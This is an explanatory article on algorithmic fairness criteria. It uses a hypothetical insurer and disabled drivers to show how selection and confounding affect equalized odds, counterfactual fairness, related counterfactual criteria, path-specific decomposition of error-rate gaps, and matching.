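In the table, 60% of the disabled drivers are poor drivers, compared with 15.6% of the others. This correlation doesn't establish any causal connection between disability and driving ability, because it could also come from how the drivers were selected for the table.

Imagine a region with 2,200 drivers in which disability and ability have nothing to do with each other. Half of the disabled drivers are poor, and so are half of the rest. One insurer turns away most poor drivers, but the law obliges it to accept disabled applicants. Many good disabled drivers go to a specialist company that offers them a better price. The insurer ends up with these customers:

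| | Drivers in the region | Share who join the insurer | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled, good | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Disabled, poor | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Other, good | 1,000 | 76% | 760 |
| Other, poor | 1,000 | 14% | 140 |

The last column is the original population of 1,000 again. If records and accidents depend on ability in the usual way, everything else follows, including the false positive rates of 40% and 16.6%. In a diagram, being a customer is a collider:

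disability → customer ← ability

The insurer has data only on its customers, so every analysis of those data conditions on the collider and opens the path. In the whole region, the same predictor would have a false positive rate of 34% and a true positive rate of 58% in both groups, so it would satisfy equalized odds.

Selection can also change an error rate without changing how anyone is treated. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start pursuing minor drug offences that mostly involve Black people. The new defendants have a low risk of violence, so judges release them before trial. The false positive rate for Black defendants then falls, because the number who would not reoffend grows while the number whom judges detain needlessly stays the same. An auditor tracking that rate would record an improvement, although the policy arguably hurts the Black community.

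Conditioning on more variables may not fix the problem. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) warn in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that tests of conditional independence on selected data may be invalid without explicit assumptions about how the data were selected.

### Hardt, Price and Srebro's two scenarios

The paper that introduced equalized odds contained a form of this problem. In the full version, Hardt and colleagues construct two scenarios that seem to call for opposite judgements about fairness, and prove that the two scenarios have identical statistics.

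Scenario I has two input features. $X_1$, such as the languages a person speaks at home, is a stand-in for the protected attribute $A$ and adds no information about the outcome $Y$ once we know $A$. $X_2$ is related to $A$ only through $Y$. Hardt and colleagues suggest a driving record as an example of $X_2$. This example works only if $Y$ captures everything that links the record to $A$, as it did when every poor driver crashed and no good driver did. A score based on $X_2$ alone seems fair and satisfies equalized odds. Adding $X_1$ makes the score more accurate, but it then looks like profiling and violates equalized odds.

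Scenario II has one feature, $X_3$, which might be income. Income correlates with race and directly predicts whether someone repays a loan. At any given income, race makes no difference to repayment. A score equal to income does not seem directly discriminatory, but it violates equalized odds. The lender has to adjust the score by race to satisfy the criterion.

To make the statistics match, Hardt and colleagues let $A$ and $Y$ take the values $-1$ and $1$, with the two groups equally large. Scenario I works as follows:

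1. The outcome $Y$ equals $y$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-2ay})$ for a person in group $a$. It therefore matches the person's group about 88% of the time.
2. The stand-in $X_1$ simply equals $A$, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus random noise from a standard bell curve.
3. Knowing $A=a$ gives odds of $e^{2a}$ that $Y=1$, and observing $X_2=x$ multiplies those odds by $e^{2x}$. The combined odds are $e^{2(a+x)}$, so the sum $A+X_2$ contains everything useful for prediction. Hardt and colleagues call this best unconstrained score $R^*$. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is $\tilde{R}=X_2$.

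Scenario II is built so that income in each group has exactly the distribution that $R^*$ has for that group in Scenario I. Since $R^*$ is $A+Y$ plus noise, this distribution is a mixture of two bell curves centred on $a+1$ and $a-1$. The odds of $Y=1$ are $e^{2X_3}$, whatever the person's group. The best unconstrained score is now income, $R^*=X_3$, and the best score that satisfies equalized odds is $\tilde{R}=X_3-A$.

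Within each group, $R^*$ has the same distribution in both scenarios. $Y$ also depends on $R^*$ in the same way in both, and $\tilde{R}$ equals $R^*-A$, so the joint distribution of $Y$, $A$ and the two scores is identical. If a lender approves everyone with $R^*>0$, then in either scenario the true positive rate is 97.7% in one group and 50% in the other, and the false positive rate is 50% in the first group and 2.3% in the second.

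Comparing two people shows why the scenarios feel so different. The first, in group $1$, has $R^*=0.5$ and a 73% chance of the good outcome. The second, in group $-1$, has $R^*=-1.5$ and a chance of about 5%. In Scenario I, they have the same driving record, $X_2=-0.5$, and their $R^*$ scores differ only because of their group. In Scenario II, they have different incomes, and $\tilde{R}$ gives them both a score of $-0.5$ by subtracting a point for group $1$ and adding one for group $-1$.

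Switching to another criterion does not help. At each value of $R^*$ the outcome occurs equally often in both groups, so $R^*$ has the central property of calibration within groups. It therefore passes a test for that property and fails equalized odds in both scenarios, although it looks like profiling in one and is just a person's income in the other. Anyone who shares the intuitions behind the two stories will think that $R^*$ should fail in the profiling scenario and pass in the income scenario, so each criterion gives the wrong result in one of them.

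Access to the features does not help either. Because $X_3=X_1+X_2$, a dataset containing all three fits both causal structures. Hardt and colleagues conclude that we learn nothing further unless we attach meaning to the features or make causal assumptions. They therefore treat a violation of equalized odds as a reason to investigate, but they don't think violating or satisfying it proves whether a predictor is fair. They think deciding that takes substantial knowledge of the domain.

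### Which causal structures make equalized odds a causal test

If we do know the causal structure, an observational criterion can sometimes replace a causal one. Anthis and Veitch (2023) show when this is possible in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. Their causal criterion is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had their protected attribute been different. A counterfactually fair predictor may use only the part of the inputs that the protected attribute does not affect.

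Their theorem concerns the paths between that unaffected part and the protected attribute. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds if and only if every such path is either

- open, with the outcome on it, or
- blocked by some variable other than the outcome.

These are the paths that carry no correlation once we condition on the outcome, as equalized odds does. A path that is blocked only because the outcome is a collider on it does not qualify, because conditioning on the outcome opens it.

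Anthis and Veitch give selection on the outcome as an example of a structure in which counterfactual fairness coincides with equalized odds. Suppose researchers predict a disease from laboratory results, and people are more likely to have laboratory work done if they have the disease or a higher socioeconomic status. Status and disease then correlate in the data, and status is connected to the results only through the disease. Counterfactual fairness coincides instead with demographic parity if the protected attribute distorts the recording of the outcome, and with calibration within groups if selection depends on the inputs.

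They checked this by adding a simulated protected attribute to census income data. A counterfactually fair predictor had an equalized odds difference of 0.002 when selection depended on the outcome, 0.09 when the outcome was distorted, and 0.08 when selection depended on the inputs.

The driving example gives the following results:

| Source of the correlation | Counterfactually fair? | Equalized odds? |
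|---|---|---|
| Poor driving causes disability | Yes | No |
| Impaired sight causes poor driving | No | No |
| Selection on disability and ability | Yes | No |
| Selection on disability and accidents | Yes | Yes |

When poor driving causes disability, disability does not affect the record, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. But the theorem's condition fails, because the path disability ← ability → record is open and the accident is not on it. When impaired sight causes poor driving, some disabled drivers have blemished records that they would not have had without their disability, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair. Both cases produce the same table, so we can't tell from equalized odds which predictor is counterfactually fair.

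The theorem strictly covers neither story. Anthis and Veitch assume that the protected attribute has no confounders, because other variables in a model do not usually cause characteristics such as race. Disability is an exception, and the original driving story depends on it. They also assume that the link between the attribute and the outcome is "purely spurious", roughly meaning that neither affects the other. Impaired sight that leads to accidents breaks this assumption. The reasoning about paths still explains the failures in the table.

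The last row belongs to a different dataset. Suppose researchers sample the region's 2,200 drivers according to whether they are disabled and whether they later have an accident. Disability and accidents may then correlate strongly in the sample. But each error rate is calculated among people with the same disability status and outcome, who are all equally likely to be sampled, so the rates remain 34% and 58% in both groups. This sampling therefore doesn't create the gap that arises when an insurer selects customers by ability.

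Anthis and Veitch also assume faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellation. Without this assumption, a predictor can satisfy equalized odds by using the protected attribute to cancel a correlation, as $\tilde{R}=X_3-A$ does in Scenario II. Baer and colleagues find that in their loan example, where credit rating lies between race and repayment, a predictor can satisfy equalized odds only through such a cancellation.

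### Evidence from outside the table

To choose between the stories, we need information that the table lacks, and the easiest to get is probably when each person became disabled. Suppose we look only at driving records from before the disability. If poor driving causes disability, 46% of the records of people who later become disabled are already blemished, compared with 19.3% for the others. If impaired sight causes poor driving, their records should look like everyone else's at first and get worse only after their sight does.

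The dates must be chosen carefully because sight often fails gradually, and a person may drive badly for years before a doctor registers the impairment. The records must also stop before any crash that caused the disability, or that crash would count as evidence of earlier bad driving.

Knowing how people became disabled also helps. Poor driving cannot cause an inherited eye disease, so if drivers with such a disease have worse records than drivers without a disability, impaired sight becomes the more likely explanation. If only drivers disabled in crashes have worse records, the original explanation becomes more plausible.

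Researchers can't assign disabilities at random, but they can sometimes randomise a treatment. For example, they could offer earlier cataract operations to a random half of a waiting list, then compare how well the two groups drive. Better driving in the group treated early would show that sight affects driving ability, but not how much of the correlation between disability and driving ability in a particular insurer's data comes from that effect, because poor driving could cause other disabilities among the same customers.

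Selection requires a different check, because timing can mislead. The insurer that loses its good disabled drivers to a competitor will also find that its disabled customers had worse records before they became disabled. Comparing its customers with everyone who holds a driving licence would reveal the selection. In the imaginary region, 40% of drivers have blemished records whether or not they are disabled, and the difference appears only among the insurer's customers. Knowing how the insurer accepts and prices applicants would also point to selection.

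The direction of causation may also vary from person to person. Some customers may have lost a leg in a crash that their own bad driving caused, while others drive badly because they cannot see well. A dataset with a single column for disability merges the two groups, and an auditor would need to know the cause of each driver's disability to separate them.

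## Equalized counterfactual odds and its limits

Two causal stories can produce the same table, so only a criterion that uses the causal diagram can tell them apart. Ritov and colleagues designed equalized counterfactual odds to do this. It tests equalized odds in an altered model, where a lottery decides who has the protected attribute:

1. Delete every arrow into the attribute $A$.
2. Give each person a new value $A^*$ at random, regardless of anything else about them.
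3. Leave every other equation in the model alone, and work out each person's new prediction $\hat{Y}^*$ and new outcome $Y^*$.
4. Check whether $\hat{Y}^* \perp A^* \mid Y^*$.

Among people who would have the same outcome after the lottery, predictions must have the same distribution in every group. The lottery can make any number of people disabled, as long as both groups have members, because the test compares rates within groups.

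In the driving example, the lottery removes the path disability ← ability → record → prediction. Both groups now contain 80% good drivers and 20% poor ones, so the same figures hold for every 1,000 drivers in either group:

| | Accident | Flagged among them | No accident | Flagged among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 good drivers | 80 | 8 | 720 | 72 |
| 200 poor drivers | 80 | 56 | 120 | 84 |
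| **All 1,000** | **160** | **64** | **840** | **156** |

The true positive rate is 64/160, or 40%, and the false positive rate is 156/840, or about 18.6%. Both rates are the same for disabled and non-disabled drivers, so the predictor satisfies equalized counterfactual odds.

The lottery changes only who counts as disabled. Everyone's ability, record and prediction stay the same, so passing the test doesn't help the drivers who are actually disabled, whose false positive rate is still 40%.

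If instead impaired sight causes poor driving, the causal graph has no arrow into disability to delete. Drivers whom the lottery makes disabled then drive worse, so the original gaps in both error rates return and the predictor fails equalized counterfactual odds.

### A shortcut and a counterexample

Ritov and colleagues offer a way to check the criterion without calculation. By their Lemma 2.16, a prediction satisfies equalized counterfactual odds if the outcome blocks every front-door path from the attribute to the prediction. The lottery deletes all the backdoor paths, leaving only paths that begin with an arrow out of the attribute. If conditioning on the outcome blocks those paths, the attribute and the prediction must be independent given the outcome.

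In the original driving diagram, no arrow leaves disability, so there is no causal path from it to block. In the reversed diagram, the path disability → ability → record → prediction is open and does not pass through the accident, so the lemma guarantees nothing.

Ritov and colleagues conclude that their criterion prohibits only causal relationships between the attribute and the prediction. This turns out to be wrong when the attribute affects the outcome. Suppose that a lottery assigns disability, and that being disabled raises the risk of an accident from 10% to 30% for good drivers and from 40% to 60% for poor ones. The predictor still uses only the driving record, which disability doesn't affect. Among 1,000 drivers of each kind:

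| | Not disabled | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Good drivers who have an accident | 80 | 240 |
| Poor drivers who have an accident | 80 | 120 |
| Flagged drivers among those with an accident | 64 | 108 |
| **True positive rate** | **40%** | **30%** |
| **False positive rate** | **18.6%** | **17.5%** |

Disability has no effect on the prediction and the lottery rules out confounding, yet the true positive rates differ by ten points. The accident is now a collider:

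disability → accident ← ability → record → prediction

Equalized odds conditions on the accident, which opens this path. Among drivers who crash, half of those without a disability are poor drivers, but only a third of those with a disability are, because disability can also explain a crash. A smaller share of the disabled drivers who crash therefore have blemished records.

Different numbers would not avoid the problem. If disability multiplied both risks by 1.5, to 15% and 60%, the true positive rates would both be 40%, but the false positive rates would be 18.6% and 16.3%. By Bayes' rule, both rates can match only if disability leaves both risks unchanged or if accidents are unrelated to ability.

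Some disabilities probably do make accidents more likely. Adding an arrow from disability to accidents in Ritov and colleagues' original example would make their predictor fail their own criterion. But both of their reasons for calling the predictor non-discriminatory would still hold, since its predictions would still not depend on disability or penalise good drivers who are disabled.

The loan example from Baer and colleagues has the same structure. Race affects repayment through credit rating, and the interest rate also affects repayment but is unrelated to race. A prediction based only on the interest rate therefore contains no information about race, but it still violates equalized odds because repayment is a collider between race and the interest rate. No arrow points into race in this diagram, so a lottery would change nothing, and the prediction also violates equalized counterfactual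 odds.

Whether Lemma 2.16 is true depends on what "front-door path" means. The term could mean a path that follows the arrows all the way from the attribute to the prediction, or any path whose first arrow points out of the attribute. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (2020) defines directed paths and backdoor paths, and the path through the accident is neither.

If the term covers only paths that follow the arrows all the way, the counterexample has no such path, and the lemma wrongly implies that the predictor passes. If the term covers every path that starts with an arrow out of the attribute, it includes the path through the accident. Conditioning on the accident opens that path, so the lemma doesn't apply. The lemma is therefore true only in the broader sense, in which a prediction satisfies the criterion if every path that starts with an arrow out of the attribute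 is blocked once we condition on the outcome. The claim that the criterion forbids only causal dependence requires the narrower sense, and is false.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, leave the outcome out of the comparison. Write $X$ for a person's other observed features and $\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}$ for the prediction they would have received if their attribute had been $a'$. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for all values of the attribute and features,

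$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}=y \mid X=x, A=a)=\Pr(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}=y \mid X=x, A=a).$$

Both sides concern the same people, those who actually have $A=a$ and $X=x$. Calculating the right-hand side takes three steps: inferring the unobserved background factors from what is known about the person, changing the attribute, and working out what the prediction would then have been.

In the original story, a disabled driver with a blemished record has a 91% chance of being a poor driver. Removing the disability changes neither their ability nor their record, so the predictor would still flag them. The predictor is therefore counterfactually fair, and it remains so if disability raises the risk of an accident. Kusner and colleagues prove that any predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect.

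If impaired sight causes poor driving, the predictor is not counterfactually fair. It flags 46% of disabled drivers but would flag only 19.3% of them if they were not disabled, so at least 58% of the flagged disabled drivers would no longer be flagged. The share is exactly 58% if removing the impairment causes no driver to be newly flagged, and could otherwise be as high as 100%. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a measure of this kind, the negative switch rate, which is the share of positive predictions that become negative in the counterfactual.

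Even someone who knew the diagram and the joint distribution perfectly could not tell where in that range the true figure lies, because nobody observes the same driver both with and without the impairment. Calculating a range instead of a single number is called partial identification. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies it to counterfactual fairness, using a diagram for predicting reoffending that has a confounder (birthplace) and a mediator (prior criminal record).

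Counterfactual fairness may require a predictor to use the protected attribute. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, including race as an input corrects this, because the regression then subtracts the part of the preference for red that race explains and leaves only aggression.

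Kusner and colleagues expect demographic attributes to share no causes with the outcome, so they did not have confounders like driving ability in mind. They also argue that any cause of a protected attribute should normally be protected too, so if race is protected, the mother's race is as well. In the driving example, this rule would protect driving ability, and the predictor would then be unfair because ability affects the record. Few people would want to protect bad driving, so the rule seems to suit race much better than disability.

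Counterfactual fairness and equalized counterfactual odds agree on both versions of the driving story in which disability has no separate effect on accidents. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) helps explain why they agree when poor driving causes disability. If no path connects the attribute to the outcome, a predictor that uses only variables unaffected by the attribute satisfies both equalized odds and counterfactual fairness. The lottery creates this situation when disability doesn't affect accidents. The two criteria can disagree once the attribute affects the outcome.

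### The priest example and perfect prediction

Ritov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a church that hires priests. Let $A$ be 1 for Christian applicants and 0 for the rest, and let $U$ be aptitude for the work, spread evenly between 0 and 2. The church gives each applicant a score $Z=A\times U$ and hires those who score at least 1.8.

An atheist with an aptitude of 1.9 scores zero and is turned away, but the church would have hired him if he were a Christian, so the process is not counterfactually fair. Ritov and colleagues say the process "clearly satisfies" equalized counterfactual odds, because the score blocks the only front-door path from religion to the decision.

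But the criterion conditions on the outcome, and the example never says what the outcome is. The answer depends entirely on this:

| If the outcome is | Hired among Christians with the outcome | Hired among others with the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score of at least 1.8 | 100% | nobody has the outcome | Passes |
| An aptitude of at least 1.8 | 100% | 0% | Fails |

When the score is the outcome, what the church is trying to predict already depends on religion. No atheist can reach 1.8, so the test compares Christians and atheists only among applicants whom the church rejects, and it finds no difference. A church may reasonably regard faith as a qualification for the priesthood. But a bank would also pass the test if it multiplied the credit scores of one race by zero and treated the result as the outcome.

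A perfect predictor always passes Ritov and colleagues' criterion, as it does ordinary equalized odds. They count this as an advantage, and the example is an extreme case of it. The predictor must stay perfect after the lottery, however. If one cause produced both disability and accidents in exactly the same drivers, predicting accidents from disability alone would be right every time, but after the lottery the two would no longer match. By contrast, a perfect predictor fails counterfactual fairness if the attribute affects the outcome.

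That favours equalized counterfactual odds only if the outcome itself is just. Kusner and colleagues describe borrowers who default because a prejudiced employer turned them down and left them out of work. A lender that foresaw every default would satisfy equalized counterfactual odds while passing on the employer's prejudice. They also discuss arrest records from a city that polices some neighbourhoods more heavily. Someone without an arrest may have broken the law without being caught, so a perfect forecast of arrests would reproduce the pattern of policing.

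An example from Ritov and colleagues shows how much the choice of outcome matters. They quote a finding that Black adults in Washington State were 2.8 times as likely as White adults to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. They treat the charge as the decision and cannabis use as the outcome, so charging Black users more often than White users would violate equalized odds. A company that trained a model on past charges would be treating the charge as the outcome, and its model could satisfy equalized odds by predicting biased charges perfectly.

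Counterfactual fairness avoids this by discarding whatever part of the outcome the attribute affects, but that can hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a school that provides tutors to students who are likely to fail. One girl is at high risk because her parents and teachers have given her less support than they would have given a boy. A model that treated her as if she had always been male might not select her for tutoring, even though this injustice has left her needing help. It therefore matters a great deal whether being flagged as high risk brings help, as it does here, or a higher insurance premium.

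### Criteria with similar names

Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, propose *individual* equalized counterfactual odds, which adds the outcome to counterfactual fairness:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a} \mid X=x, Y_{A\leftarrow a}=y, A=a)=\Pr(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'} \mid X=x, Y_{A\leftarrow a'}=y, A=a).$$

Equalized counterfactual odds requires, roughly, that a patient and their counterfactual self receive the same prediction if they would have the same outcome. The motivation comes from medicine, where the prediction that benefits a patient depends on the outcome. Underestimating a patient's risk leaves disease untreated, while overestimating it leads to needless treatment.

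| | Equalized odds | Equalized counterfactual odds | Individual version | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor driving causes disability | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Impaired sight causes poor driving | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Disability assigned by lottery raises accident risk | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The same, but with a perfect predictor | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

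The individual version avoids the collider problem because it also holds the person's actual features fixed. Everyone with a given record gets the same prediction, and disability doesn't change the record, so opening a path between disability and ability makes no difference. But a perfect predictor always satisfies this criterion, even if it reproduces injustice in the outcome. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) calls the individual version a stronger form of counterfactual fairness, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) presents the matching outcome as an additional requirement. The individual version isn't stronger, because it compares only cases whose outcomes match. As the last row shows, a predictor can satisfy it and still fail counterfactual fairness.

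To train a model that meets the criterion, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues penalise errors on real patients, errors on simulated versions of those patients with a different value of the protected attribute, and differences between the two predictions when the outcomes match. They tried this on hospital records, predicting deaths and long stays, with a neural network generating the simulated patients. Making the model fairer by this standard reduced its accuracy. Their diagram has no arrows into the protected attribute, so it leaves out the kind of confounding in the driving example. They also give no guarantee that the simulated patients are right, even if the diagram is.

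Stephen Pfohl, the first author, took a different approach in a 2025 paper with colleagues. They assume that groups differ in how common some unobserved confounder is, but they don't treat group membership as a cause of anything. Their remedy is to compare the groups' error rates after adjusting for those differences, without simulating people.

*Counterfactual equalized odds* sounds almost identical to Ritov and colleagues' criterion but changes a different variable. Coston and colleagues define it as

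$$\hat{Y} \perp A \mid Y^0,$$

where $Y^0$ is the outcome a person would have if nobody intervened. The protected attribute stays as it is. The aim is to stop successful help from looking like a mistaken prediction. Suppose tutoring always works but clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys get it. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will then have a higher ordinary false positive rate for boys, because some of the boys it rightly flagged went on to pass.

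*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) simulates a school where 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail without a tutor. Of the students who need a tutor, 60% in the minority and 40% in the majority already have one. Suppose a predictor has equal ordinary error rates in both groups, flagging 80% of the students who actually fail and 10% of those who pass. If tutoring always works, this predictor flags 52% of the majority students who need a tutor but only 38% of such minority students. If the school gave tutors only to flagged students, minority students who need help would be worse off than before.

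Coston and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated data where one group was more likely to receive treatment. Their model began with a false negative rate of 50% in both groups, averaged over risk scores and measured against the outcome each person would have had without treatment. A standard correction that equalized the ordinary error rates raised this rate to 64% in the group that received less treatment and 58% in the other.

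None of this removes the confounding in the driving example. Suppose the accidents in the table are the ones that would happen if the insurer did nothing. Then $Y^0$ is the accident outcome already in the table, and the gaps are the same as before. Mishler and colleagues note that the two kinds of error rate are equal when the intervention has no effect.

Coston and colleagues chose not to change the protected attribute partly for practical reasons. Counterfactual fairness would either rule out important predictors, such as a family's history with child welfare services, or require a complete causal model that nobody has. Their criterion assumes that the data include everything that influenced both past decisions and the outcome without treatment. This assumption is also untestable, but it is more modest.

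*An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) extends counterfactual equalized odds to combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex together. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) proves that, for almost every distribution of the population, no Pareto-efficient policy satisfies counterfactual equalized odds. A policy is Pareto efficient if no available alternative serves one of the decision-maker's aims better without serving another worse. This resembles the earlier result on infra-marginality, and it suggests that equalizing error rates still sets back at least one of the decision-maker's aims, even when outcomes are measured without treatment.

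The similar names have also led some work to mix the ideas. *FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) presents a software toolkit for auditing medical models. One component defines error rates by the outcome without treatment, but the paper describes these rates as showing what would happen if people were randomly assigned to groups. Another component drops the treatment and makes group membership the hypothetical intervention. In practice, both components shuffle the group labels in the data and check whether the real gaps are larger than the gaps after shuffling.

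Souligne and Subbian tried the toolkit on a model that predicts which glaucoma patients will have surgery within six months of diagnosis. The model flagged 78% of the White women who went on to have surgery and 45% of the White men. Yet the overall disparities were consistent with chance under the shuffling test. Souligne and Subbian warn that such a result may reflect a weak link between group and outcome rather than a fair model, and that the test doesn't measure causal effects.

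The lottery in equalized counterfactual odds assigns the disability itself, so shuffling labels is not a substitute for it. If we shuffle the disability labels in the driving table, both groups have on average a false positive rate of 18.6% and a true positive rate of 40%, as they did after the lottery in the original story. But shuffling would give the same rates even if impaired sight caused poor driving, because moving a label doesn't change how anyone sees. A lottery that impaired people's sight would then make some of them worse drivers, and the gap between the groups would remain.

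## Measuring how much of the gap the confounder explains

A predictor can only pass or fail equalized counterfactual odds and related criteria. A real predictor may take disability as an input, use other inputs that disability affects, and also reflect a confounder. An auditor who finds a 23-point gap in false positive rates would want to know how many of those points come from each source. One approach splits the gap by causal path. Another makes the groups alike in a variable that might explain the gap and measures how much of the gap remains.

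### Splitting the gap by causal path

In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) divide an error-rate gap into the parts due to the direct arrow from the protected attribute to the prediction, the indirect paths through mediators, and the spurious paths. They do this partly because plaintiffs under US discrimination law are expected to connect a disparity to a particular practice.

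Their opening example shows why error rates alone can't do this. A yes/no trait always coincides with race, and race alone determines whether a defendant has prior convictions. One classifier flags defendants by race, another by prior convictions, and a third by the trait. All three flag the same people, so each has the same 100-point gap in false positive rates, even though the first uses race directly, the second uses something race affects, and the third uses something that merely accompanies race.

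To separate these cases, Zhang and Bareinboim ask what would have happened to the same people under different conditions. For accident-free drivers, we can line up four flag rates:

1. the actual rate among non-disabled drivers;
2. the rate for those same drivers if the predictor received "disabled" as an input and all its other inputs stayed the same;
3. the rate for those same drivers if they really were disabled, so that any input that disability affects changes too;
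4. the actual rate among disabled drivers.

The second rate adds only the direct arrow to the first, and the third adds the indirect paths. The last step replaces one group of people with another while treating both as disabled, so any change in the rate comes from other differences between the groups.

In symbols, let $A=1$ mean disabled, let $Y=0$ mean no accident, and let $W_0$ be the values that the predictor's other inputs would take if the person were not disabled. The direct, indirect and spurious error rates are

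$$ER^d_{0,1}=\Pr(\hat{Y}_{1,W_0}=1\mid A=0,Y=0)-\Pr(\hat{Y}_{0}=1\mid A=0,Y=0),$$

$$ER^i_{1,0}=\Pr(\hat{Y}_{1,W_0}=1\mid A=0,Y=0)-\Pr(\hat{Y}_{1}=1\mid A=0,Y=0),$$

$$ER^s_{1,0}=\Pr(\hat{Y}_{1}=1\mid A=0,Y=0)-\Pr(\hat{Y}_{1}=1\mid A=1,Y=0),$$

and the whole gap is

$$ER_{0,1}=ER^d_{0,1}-ER^i_{1,0}-ER^s_{1,0}.$$

The minus signs appear only because the indirect and spurious rates are defined in the reverse direction, from disabled to non-disabled. The intermediate terms cancel, so the formula holds for any predictor and any causal model. The original definitions also fix the outcome by intervention, but this makes no difference here because accidents don't affect the record. Zhang and Bareinboim give three more versions that take the steps in other orders. The split can depend on the order, for instance if a predictor penalizes only disabled drivers for a bad record.

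The two driving stories have the same gap but split it differently:

| | Others, actual rate | Others, with "disabled" as input | Others, if really disabled | Disabled, actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor driving causes disability | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 40.0% |
| Impaired sight causes poor driving | 16.6% | 16.6% | 44.7% | 40.0% |

In the original story, nothing changes until the last step, so the whole 23.4-point gap is spurious, as is the 26-point gap in true positive rates.

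In the impaired-sight story, the indirect part is 28.1 points and the spurious part is −4.7. These figures assume that impaired sight never turns a poor driver into a good one. Without that assumption, the third rate could be as high as 48.0%, which would make the two parts 31.4 and −8.0.

This story has a spurious part even though it contains no confounder, because accidents are now an effect of disability and the comparison includes only people who avoided them. Disabled drivers who avoid accidents are disproportionately those who drive well despite poor sight. If the accident-free non-disabled drivers also had poor sight, they would drive worse on average than these disabled drivers.

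The spurious part of the gap can therefore come from something other than the confounder. In the earlier counterexample, a lottery assigned disability, which ruled out confounding, yet the formula would still count the whole ten-point gap in true positive rates as spurious. An auditor who wants to know how much of the gap the confounder explains also has to check whether conditioning on the outcome has opened a path.

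In the original story, we can work out the split without measuring ability, because the diagram implies that the direct and indirect parts are zero. In general, Zhang and Bareinboim's method requires measured variables that block the spurious paths into any inputs that the attribute or the outcome affects, and these variables must not lie on a causal path to the inputs. The impaired-sight story fails this condition even if ability is measured, because ability is the only variable that could block the path between accidents and records, and it is also a mediator.

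### What the split found in practice

Zhang and Bareinboim first tried the method on simulated data, where they knew the causal model. An ordinary classifier had a false positive rate 47.6 points lower in one group than in the other. The direct effect raised that group's rate by 38.1 points, but the indirect and spurious effects more than offset the increase.

They then trained a second classifier whose gap had to be half as large. Its accuracy stayed at 90.4% and the gap fell to 23.8 points, but the direct effect grew to 62.0 points. The direct effect partly offset the indirect and spurious effects, so increasing it reduced the total. An auditor looking only at error rates would have recorded an improvement. A third classifier, which had to halve each effect separately, was 90.1% accurate and had the same 23.8-point gap, made up of a direct effect of 19.1 points, an indirect effect of −19.4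 and a spurious effect of −23.6.

They also trained their own classifiers on the COMPAS data, using race, prior convictions and other demographic information. When they limited the racial gap in false positive rates to one point, the gap fell from 7.7 points to 0.5 and accuracy fell from 74.6% to 73.7%. They could not estimate the direct effect of race in either classifier, because the data did not meet their condition once prior convictions were an input.

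With prior convictions removed, an unconstrained classifier had a direct effect of 6.6 points. A classifier with a limit on the gap had a direct effect of 1.5 points in the other direction. Limiting the direct effect reduced it to 0.1 points, with an accuracy of 72.1%. The indirect and spurious parts were not reported for any of these classifiers, so the experiment does not show how much of the racial gap a confounder explains.

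### Matching

Matching is an older technique from medicine and the social sciences. To compare disabled drivers with others of the same ability, we keep all 100 disabled drivers and choose 40 good and 60 poor drivers from the other 900. On average, the two sets of 100 then have the same false positive rate (40%), true positive rate (61.4%) and accident rate (28%). In both sets, 37.4% of flagged drivers have accidents.

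*Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang, 2023) uses matching to resolve the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity (equal predictive value). *Matched* equalized odds and *matched* predictive parity apply the same two tests after making the groups alike in the relevant characteristics.

The conflict, which Chouldechova proved, comes from unequal outcome rates. If $p$ is the share of a group with the outcome, Bayes' rule gives

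$$\frac{\Pr(Y=1\mid \hat{Y}=1)}{\Pr(Y=0\mid \hat{Y}=1)}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}.$$

Matching on everything that makes the outcome rates differ gives both groups the same $p$, and the conflict disappears.

*Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, 2024) describes a stronger conclusion, that with perfect matching a fair system satisfies both criteria and an unfair one fails both to the same extent. Only part of this follows from equal outcome rates. A predictor that satisfies matched equalized odds must also satisfy matched predictive parity, but the reverse is not true. Suppose a predictor flags 80% of the disabled drivers who crash and 20% of those who don't, but only 40% and 10% of the matched non-disabled drivers. If 28% of each group crash, it flags disabled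 drivers twice as often, yet about 61% of the flagged drivers in each group will crash. To detect this disparity, we also have to compare accident rates among the drivers it did not flag.

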